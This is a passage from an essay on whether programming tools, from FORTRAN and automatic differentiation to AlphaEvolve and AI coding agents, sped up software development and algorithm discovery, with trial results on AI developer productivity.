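EURISKO then slowed down, and Lenat couldn't get it going again. Its changes to itself led to too few further changes, so k was below 1 even though the program could rewrite the rules it used for rewriting. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, by which he meant the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options. EURISKO made its changes blindly or by simple rules.

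Lenat thought instead that the program stalled because it knew too little about the world, so he started Cyc, a long project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's career. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had not explained what was wrong with it. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single program that stalled, since it lacked both insight and knowledge.

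### A C compiler by sixteen AI agents

In February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reported that AI had written a compiler with almost no human help on the code itself. Its author, Carlini, works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. Each copy picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file so that no other copy would take it, merged its changes into the shared code and started on the next task.

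Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a compiler of 100,000 lines in Rust for just under $20,000. That is about ten weeks' pay at the average US salary that Cummins used for LLVM. The compiler could build a working Linux for three kinds of processor and several large database programs, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the standard collections. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test collections but couldn't compile any large real project.

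The price doesn't include Carlini's time, which he spent mostly on tests and other ways of telling the agents whether they were making progress. It also doesn't include the work of earlier compiler writers. The agents had no internet access, but they had existing test suites, and their training very likely included the source code of existing compilers.

The agents also relied on GCC, a finished compiler they could check their own against. FORTRAN's team had no such compiler. Linux is one enormous program, so at first all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of the selected files, and an agent could narrow down which by recompiling some of them with GCC. Different agents could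 then work on different faults.

The compiler fell well short of GCC. It had no reliable assembler or linker (the program that joins compiled pieces together), so Carlini used GCC's. It also relied on GCC to compile a small part of Linux that had to fit into 32 kilobytes, because its own output took more than 60. Even with all its optimisations on, the code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with none. By the end, new features and bug fixes often broke something that had worked, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

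Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, he was generally impressed and judged it a "competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might write. Like IT, the compiler that Perlis's student spent a summer on, the agents' compiler followed a known design and left out the hardest optimisation. But it handles far larger programs than anything from the 1950s, and machines did much of the work of writing it.

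This would count as a round of feedback only if the new compiler, or something people learned from building it, made the next model better or cheaper. Carlini reports no such effect. He used the same project to test the whole Claude 4 series, and the compilers improved because Anthropic trained better models.

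## Did better programming tools speed up the discovery of algorithms?

An algorithm is a method for solving a problem that is precise enough for a computer to follow. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get the same result with less computation. If most algorithms are like Knuth's parsing method, which he could have worked out on paper, better programming tools can't have done much to speed up their discovery. Tools could still help people share algorithms, help them test ideas more quickly, or search for new algorithms automatically.

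### Passing algorithms on

SHARE's members first exchanged routines in assembly language, which helped only people with the same kind of computer. By late 1958, according to Backus, SHARE had made FORTRAN its second official language for exchanging programs, after its own assembly language. His team had not expected nearly identical languages to run on other IBM machines, let alone on other makers' computers, but they soon did. People could therefore keep using a FORTRAN routine after the machine it was written on had been replaced.

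The 1954 plan for FORTRAN listed sorting, simultaneous equations, differential equations and linear programming as possible additions to the language. Libraries ended up supplying most of these. FORTRAN II let programmers compile parts of a program separately (Backus and Heising, *FORTRAN*, 1964), which made libraries easier to provide because one person could compile a routine once and others could call it from their own programs.

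In 1960 the journal *Communications of the ACM* began a regular section of algorithms written in ALGOL, and readers who tried them sent in corrections. Tony Hoare published Quicksort there in 1961. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, moving smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeating this on each part. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, Hoare recalled that he had struggled to explain the method until a course on ALGOL taught him about procedures that call themselves. He already had the idea, so ALGOL helped him express it more than discover it.

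Numerical libraries grew partly out of such publications. James Wilkinson and Christian Reinsch collected ALGOL procedures for linear algebra in a 1971 handbook, and a project at Argonne National Laboratory turned many of them into a FORTRAN library, EISPACK. Python programmers now get similar routines from NumPy, a free library. A forum post, *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, describes multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers. NumPy took about 40 milliseconds, while a simple Python loop took 130 to 140 seconds, more than 3,000 times as long. The post attributes much of the difference to better algorithms and only part to the faster language.

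A person who calls NumPy benefits from decades of other people's work without having to know it exists. But everything in the library was already known, so the 3,000-fold gain is evidence that tools spread algorithms, but little evidence of how fast people find new ones. Sharing code could speed up discovery indirectly, by giving researchers a working program to improve instead of a description to code from scratch. It is hard to tell how often that happened.

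### Gradients without hand derivation

An effect is more likely to be visible in machine learning, because its researchers test ideas by running them. To train a neural network, a program adjusts the network's parameters, sometimes billions of them, to reduce the error in its predictions. The program needs the gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. Researchers used to derive formulas for the gradient by hand, write code for them, and do both again whenever they changed the network's design.

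Automatic differentiation takes over that work. The software records each simple operation as it calculates the error, then works backward through the record, applying the chain rule of calculus to one operation at a time. Suppose a model predicts y as w × x + b. With w = 2, b = 1 and x = 3, it predicts 7, but the correct answer is 10.

| Forward step | Value | Backward step: change in error per unit change in this value |
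|---|---|---|
| p = w × x | 6 | −6, so for w it is −6 × 3 = −18 |
| q = p + b | 7 | −6, and the same for b |
| r = q − 10 | −3 | 2 × r = −6 |
| error = r² | 9 | 1 |

The right-hand column runs from the bottom up. By its figures, raising w by 0.01 should lower the error by about 0.18, and recalculating with w = 2.01 gives an error of 8.82, which agrees. The backward pass takes only a few operations for each forward one, however many parameters there are. For a model with a million parameters, finding the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take a million extra runs.

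Seppo Linnainmaa described reverse-mode automatic differentiation in 1970, but it became routine in machine learning only in the 2010s, with frameworks such as Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Researchers using these frameworks write only the forward calculation, and the software computes the derivatives. This saves labour and avoids errors in deriving them by hand, but it is much harder to establish whether it sped up research.

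In the best-known measurement from those years, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Frameworks spread over the same period, but the field also gained money, graphics processors and people. The series also starts with AlexNet, so it can't show whether progress was slower before frameworks. Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet without a framework, writing his own code for it, including the code for gradients.

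No well-known study has tested this by comparing similar research groups with and without a framework. The formula for overall speed-up suggests the gain in any one project was moderate. If deriving and coding gradients took a fifth of a project's time and then took no time, the project would finish 1.25 times as fast. The larger effect may have been that researchers tried designs whose gradients nobody would have wanted to derive by hand, but there are no earlier completion times for those designs to compare with.

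### Programs that search for better programs

In 1987 Henry Massalin described his superoptimizer, a program that discovered short algorithms without mathematical insight. It tried every possible sequence of instructions from a chosen list, shortest first, and ran each one on a few test inputs, which quickly eliminated nearly all the wrong ones.

The superoptimizer found four arithmetic instructions for the Motorola 68000 processor that calculate the sign of a number: 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A programmer would normally write comparisons and jumps to do this. These instructions instead use the carry bit, which the processor sets when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow. Register A starts with the number, and register B can start with any value.

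| Instruction | Number is 5 | Number is −5 | Number is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | A = 10, carry 0 | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 | B = 0, carry 0 |
| Replace A with 0 − A − carry | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 9, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B = 1 | B = −1 | B = 0 |

Exhaustive search works only for very short programs. With 40 instructions to choose from, there are 2.6 million possible sequences of four instructions and about 17 billion billion sequences of twelve. Testing all the sequences of twelve at a million per second would take half a million years.

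FFTW is a library for computing Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. It avoids most of that search by starting from known mathematics. Its code generator, genfft, which Matteo Frigo described in a 1999 paper, expands a standard formula for a transform of a given size into individual additions and multiplications, simplifies them, and writes the result as a C program. FFTW then times different combinations of these programs on the user's machine and keeps a fast one.

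Frigo reported that genfft had unexpectedly produced new algorithms and had reduced the arithmetic in some known ones. So a programming tool did discover algorithms, but the discoveries were modest. They saved operations for transforms of particular sizes but did not change how the work grows with the length of the signal.

In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a program, called the evaluator, that scores candidates. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator compiles and scores the results, and the system keeps the best correct programs to build on in the next round. It also keeps some variety among them so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

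Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small routine that does much of the arithmetic in training its Gemini models, by 23 per cent on average. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The two figures fit together if the kernel took about a twentieth of the training time, since

f = (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.05.

Another program it found, for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. These percentages are small, but they apply to very large computing bills. The saving in labour was proportionally bigger, because optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineers' time.

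AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it for that case in 56 years.

Setting up such a search can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent significant effort over many months learning which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions. Carlini likewise spent most of his time on tests while AI agents wrote his compiler. The approach also depends on having an evaluator, so it suits kernels, which a machine can check and time in seconds, much better than questions for which nobody can write a scoring program.

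### Algorithm families since 1940

If better tools had sped up discovery a great deal, algorithms should have improved faster in later decades. Sherry and Thompson looked for improvements in 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each containing algorithms that find exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input than that of earlier algorithms in the family. On average, a family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

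Algorithm discovery slowed after the 1970s. In that decade, researchers found the first algorithms for 23 new families and improved the algorithms for 34 per cent of the families already known. Both rates fell in later decades, while programmers gained terminals, personal computers, better languages and the internet.

The history of one family of algorithms suggests why. The maximum subarray problem asks which unbroken stretch of a list of numbers has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method whose number of steps grows as n³, where n is the length of the list. Grenander soon reduced this to n², Michael Shamos to n log n, and Jay Kadane to n in 1982. For a list of a million numbers, n³ is a billion billion and n is a million. No method can improve on Kadane's growth rate, because any method has to read every number. Programming tools had little to do with these improvements.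 According to Jon Bentley, who told the story in 1984, Kadane designed his method within a minute of hearing about the problem at a seminar.

Sherry and Thompson suggest that other algorithm families may also have reached their theoretical limits, or that researchers made the easy discoveries first. Researchers may also have moved to approximate algorithms, which the study leaves out. Any of these could have hidden a benefit from better tools.

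About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because somebody replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1971, for instance, Knuth found a much faster way to arrange items in a search tree, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker improved on it the same year. For the families in between, the rate of improvement depends heavily on the size of the problem.

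| Size of the input | Improvement per year, median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

An algorithm that takes n log n steps instead of n² needs about 100 times fewer steps when n is a thousand and about 33 million times fewer when n is a billion. So the same discovery helps more as data grow.

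These figures ignore constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps counts the same as one that takes n. Sherry and Thompson checked whether newer algorithms tend to have larger constants, and found almost no difference in the 65 per cent of families where they could reconstruct the steps. But the measure still leaves out constant-factor improvements like those made by genfft and AlphaEvolve's kernel, so it can't show whether tools sped up that sort of work.

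### How much faster solvers became

Solvers for linear and integer programming provide a more practical measure, because people can run old and new versions on the same problems. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest mix of feeds that gives an animal enough protein. Integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route.

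The most quoted figure comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), citing the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speed-up of 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the CPLEX solver, compared successive versions of the solver and found that integer programming became about 29,000 times faster between 1991 and 2007 on the same hardware.

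Progress appears to have been slower after that. Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020 and found that the newer algorithms were about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for integer programming.

| Source | Period | Gain from algorithms | Per year | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST, one linear problem | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 104% | 1,000 |
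| Bixby, integer | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | 90% | Held constant |
| Koch and colleagues, linear | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% | 20 |
| Koch and colleagues, integer | 2001–2020 | 50 | 23% | 20 |

The drop is partly due to a difference in method. PCAST's example is a single problem, which people quote because the gain was so large. Koch and colleagues averaged over many problems, and they warned that their figures understate progress because the old solvers could not finish some problems at all. Even so, a fall from about 90 to 23 per cent a year is large, and it does not support the idea that better tools made solvers improve faster and faster.

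Bixby's account does contain a hint that software work mattered. The biggest single jump came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers went through decades of published theory and put the useful parts into the solver. Some of that theory came from work Ralph Gomory published in 1958, long before anybody made his methods work well in a general solver. Better tools might have shortened the delay, but so might more confidence, because many experts had believed that Gomory's methods were useless in practice.

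Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied a wider mix of areas, which AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) lists as logical satisfiability problems, chess, Go, factoring large numbers, integer programming and machine learning. Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware had, and that they had improved in fairly smooth steps. Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps. The two results are compatible, because a chess program improves through hundreds of small changes, while an algorithm's growth rate changes only when somebody finds a fundamentally better method.

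### Why timing cannot identify the cause

Hardware and algorithms have improved at roughly the same rate. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Overcoming Bias, calls this a coincidence in need of explanation. Large companies produce hardware through coordinated research, whereas algorithms come from much looser efforts. One possible explanation is that faster computers drive both. They let researchers run more experiments and make it worthwhile to solve larger problems, where a better algorithm saves more.

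It is hard to tell how much programming tools contributed to the discovery of algorithms. Between 1960 and 2020, algorithms improved while languages and libraries got better, computers became vastly faster, universities trained far more computer scientists, and companies had more reason to pay for efficient methods. Because these changes happened together, we can't separate their effects using dates alone. Measured progress can also speed up without any new discovery, because people start using an existing algorithm on larger inputs.

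The slowdown after the 1970s doesn't prove that tools were useless either. Suppose finding an improvement became twice as hard because the easy ones were gone, while better tools made researchers 1.5 times as productive. Discovery would slow by a quarter, but without the tools it would have slowed by half.

Stronger evidence comes from discoveries that can be traced to a tool. For example, programs produced Massalin's four instructions, Frigo's transforms and AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications. Judging by these cases, tools contributed very little to the discovery of algorithms before 2025. They probably contributed more by making experiments easier to run, especially in machine learning, but nobody has shown how much. Compilers also made existing algorithms run faster, though only by perhaps 4 per cent a year.

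### Algorithms found by AI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI models began to discover important algorithms directly. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Seven weeks later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that settled a question people had worked on for decades.

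Their problem was the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wanted to know whether a method that makes no random choices can always find this tree in time proportional to the number of possible links. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

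Credit is easier to assign here than in the historical record, because the researchers said where the ideas came from. The model found a method and an argument that it works by reasoning, which is the part that Knuth and Kadane did in their heads. Easier coding was not the reason, and a better compiler would not have helped. Programming did help with some of the other results, because their proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so people could rely on the proofs before they understood them.

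The spanning-tree algorithm matters much less in practice than in mathematics. The best earlier method without random choices took time proportional to m multiplied by the inverse Ackermann function. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that this function is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. A method that makes random choices had reached time proportional to m in 1995, and a university lecture slide, *Minimum Spanning Tree*, describes that method as "Probably not practical, but very interesting".

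Constant factors matter here too. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reports that the first explicit bound for the new approach was 944 comparisons per link. Joseph Kruskal's 1956 method starts by sorting the links by cost, which takes about 19 comparisons per link for a million links. Sorting would need more than 944 comparisons per link only in a network with around 2⁹⁴⁵ links, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

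Zadeh then reduced the bound to 5.824 comparisons per link, fewer than sorting requires except in small networks. He also proved that some networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per link with any method, so the bound can't fall by more than another factor of 3.55. But these counts exclude the time a program spends deciding what to compare, which could easily outweigh the saving.

Matrix multiplication shows an even wider gap between theory and practice. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers the ordinary way takes about n³ operations. Strassen's method took about n to the power 2.81, and later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, in early October and proved in November that no method can do better. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n to the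 power 2.25 is a billion, which looks like a thousandfold saving.

OpenAI's first proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. By the end of October, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had each given an explicit algorithm. Pass's algorithm obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications, and repeats this step in many variables. By his formula, the exponent beats the old record only when c is at least 10 and there are enough variables and repetitions. He calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. The thousandfold saving therefore applies only to tables far too large to store, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

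Sherry and Thompson had already named matrix multiplication as an exception to their finding about constant factors. As far as they knew, nobody had implemented the record-holding methods from 1990 onwards. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel did not lower the exponent in matrix multiplication's running time, but it saved Google computing time.

The standard fast Fourier transform takes about N log N operations for N points. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports a proof by OpenAI that the number of operations needed is close to N times the square root of log N, at least for circuits that use only linear operations. For a million points, this lowers the factor multiplying N from about 20 to 4.5, before counting the new method's constants. So the new method can save at most a small factor at ordinary sizes, and it has to beat FFTW, which its developers have been tuning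 since the 1990s.

Other researchers are already building on results like these. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives a nearly linear-time method for finding the set of links with the least total weight whose removal splits a network in two. One step uses a fast spanning-tree algorithm, and the paper cites both the new one by Khanna, Putterman and Song and the one from 1995. The 1995 algorithm would probably have been enough, since the paper's own method also makes random choices.

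## How do AI coding tools compare with the earlier cases?

Most programmers ask AI to add a feature, fix a bug or write some tests, which is the sort of work that sellers of compilers and code generators also promised to shorten. Few use it to look for new algorithms. The first AI tools to spread widely, such as GitHub Copilot, suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Coding agents, which are language models that can open files and run commands, do more. The programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

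### Requests with more than one meaning

Under the rules of FORTRAN, X = A + B has exactly one meaning, but a request to an AI agent such as "add a page where members can see what they owe" could mean several things. For example, it is unclear whether the page should include a payment that the bank is still processing. The agent has to ask or pick an answer, so it takes over some of the design, as well as some of the debugging and testing. The automated share f can therefore be larger for an agent than it was for a compiler.

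However, an agent may misread a clear request or write code that fails. Compilers have faults too, but each fix applies to every program compiled afterwards. A compiler can even be proved correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic optimising compiler for C. Nobody could do the same for a language model that takes requests in English, because no exact rule defines the right output for each request. Programmers rarely read a compiler's output, but somebody has to check an agent's code, which reduces the time saved.

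### Copilot and the company trials

The best-known early figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 55.8 per cent less time than those without it, making them about 2.3 times as fast. *Dear Diary* (2024) reports that 95 professional programmers took part in spring 2022, and that about as many finished with Copilot as without it. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft.

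The task, writing a very basic server, suited the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that it is unlike most software work and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The task also involved only coding. If coding is a sixth of a project, as Brooks estimated, making it 2.3 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.1 times as fast.

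Later trials were closer to ordinary work and mostly found smaller gains. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the Copilot group completed tasks 42 per cent faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial at Google, estimated the gain at about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that every study extending the test to a broader group of developers found a smaller gain than GitHub's. The largest field experiment it covers, in three organisations, found a gain of roughly half GitHub's figure, with less experienced developers benefiting most.

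Some of the field experiments also counted lines of code, commits or pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to review) and found increases of 14 to 51 per cent. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise all of these counts without more work getting done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several.

All of these trials tested tools that agents have since surpassed, but the trials still show how much a result from one small exercise can shrink in ordinary work.

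### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, designed their trial to avoid the problems with earlier ones. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude models from early 2025. After finishing the work and making any changes requested in the project's usual review, they reported the total time. Because the tasks were fixed before the random assignment, nobody could look more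 productive by splitting one task in two.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19 per cent longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers used the forecasts to correct for this. With only 16 developers in the study, the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

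The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of the tool, which is what a company asks about when it surveys its staff.

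Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 per cent of their time and waiting took 4 per cent. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they accepted. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. The researchers treat these as tentative explanations for the slowdown, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

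People often conclude more from the trial than it establishes. Its participants knew their code exceptionally well, and the researchers thought AI might well help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected more reliable models to change the result. But the gap between developers' beliefs and the measured times casts doubt on every later survey that didn't measure time.

### The developers who would not work without AI

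METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its February 2026 report covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The table converts the main results so far into speeds, where 1 means that AI made no difference.

| Trial | Work | Time with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
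| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | One small exercise | 55.8% less | 2.3 |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024 | One task at Google | About 21% less | 1.3 |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Developers' own tasks | 19% more | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Developers' own tasks | 18% less | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Developers' own tasks | 4% less | 1.04 (0.9 to 1.2) |

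The 10 returning developers apparently went from being slowed down to being sped up within a year, though both of the later ranges include no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30 and 50 per cent said they held tasks back, and one said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only 2.

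A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and two take 1 hour each. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If the developer leaves out the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial records a cut from 80 hours to 72, a speed-up of 1.11 times.

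METR also cut its pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50, which gave developers even less reason to put up with working without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and could not say how long any one task had taken. As with FORTRAN at General Motors, the old method was no longer a realistic alternative to compare with.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see who gained most. The speed-up was 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25 per cent, though the highest of 57 estimates is probably partly due to luck. Even the promising tasks that still made it into the trial did not come close to a doubling of speed.

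People's estimates of their own gains are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed if people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That month fell within the first trial, in which experienced developers lost time. The two groups were different, so one result doesn't refute the other, but the estimate resembles the mistaken beliefs of the developers in that trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had its earlier findings in mind.

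There is less evidence on the quality of the code. Becker and colleagues found that changes made with and without AI looked similar in quality and needed about the same amount of work after review. But the developers had spent time cleaning up their code, and their projects had strict standards. In the later trial, some developers told METR that their code, documentation or tests differed depending on whether they had used AI. If so, the times recorded with and without AI are not for the same product. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 46 per cent of developers said they did not trust AI output (cited on Dubach's blog, 2026). The most common frustration, reported by 66 per cent, was code that was almost right.

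Together, the trials make it likely that agents were speeding up experienced developers by the end of 2025, and by more than the measured 4 to 18 per cent cut in time, though how much more is unknown. They can't show how much the agents of late 2026 help, because those are considerably more capable.

### Forty-five times as much code

The most striking figures for the newest tools come from the companies that make them. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, from the amended version, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024.

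The first figure depends on which code one counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier claimed that AI wrote 90 per cent of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share at the time was closer to 50 per cent of the code that engineers merged into the company's programs. Including single-use scripts would have brought it closer to 90 per cent.

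Even an exact figure for Claude's share of the code would be a poor measure of speed. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024. Claude's share is now 90 per cent whether the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 900, or the engineer writes 10 and Claude writes 90. Total output has grown tenfold in the first case and hasn't changed in the second.

FORTRAN is a close precedent. By the autumn of 1958 it was producing more than half of the new machine instructions at the installations that could run it. That share showed that customers had adopted the compiler, but it didn't measure how much labour they saved. If an installation produced half its instructions with FORTRAN, and each of those took a quarter as much labour as before, total labour fell from 1 to 0.5 + 0.125, a speed-up of 1.6. If each took half as much labour, the speed-up was only 1.33. Compilers now produce nearly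 all machine instructions, and people no longer treat that share as a measure of productivity.

In one respect the 1958 count was a better measure, because FORTRAN's programs were about as long as handwritten ones. Nobody has established that for AI. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers produced 47 per cent more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. The work also took 19 per cent longer with AI, so they wrote roughly 24 per cent more lines per hour actually worked (1.47/1.19). Some of the extra code may have been useful, but counting lines would have shown a productivity gain even though the developers took longer to finish their tasks.

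Anthropic's earlier figure gives another reason for doubt. According to The Decoder, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that figure and the 45-fold figure measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. At 45 times the 2024 rate, an engineer would finish a year's worth of 2024 work in under six working days. It seems more likely that the amount of code grew much faster than the amount of finished work, or that Anthropic calculated the two figures differently.

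Pull requests are somewhat closer to finished work. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, which introduces a tool for tracking them, reports that engineers merged 67 per cent more pull requests per day as their use of Claude Code increased, at a time when 70 to 90 per cent of code was written with its help. Anthropic calls the measure incomplete. It has the weakness that METR pointed out, and other things at the company changed too. Still, the figures illustrate that a tool can help write up to 90 per cent of the code while merged pull requests rise to only about 1.7 times their earlier rate.

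### When checking takes longer than writing

Newer figures again suggest that a tool that only wrote code would save little. Dubach puts coding at 25 to 35 per cent of the work of developing software, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. He also cites a company that monitors 250,000 developers and found that the median developer codes for 52 minutes a day, about 11 per cent of a 40-hour week, which would lower the limit to 1.12. Agents can exceed these limits because they also debug, test and explain code, but they add the new task of checking their work.

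Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a change takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes on the request and the wait, then 15 minutes checking the result. If the result is no good, the developer throws it away and does the work by hand. The expected time is

25 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes,

where p is the chance that the result is usable.

| Chance of a usable result | Expected time | Speed-up |
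|---|---|---|
| 44% | 59 minutes | 1.02 |
| 70% | 43 minutes | 1.4 |
| 90% | 31 minutes | 1.9 |
| 100%, still checked | 25 minutes | 2.4 |
| 100%, unchecked | 10 minutes | 6 |

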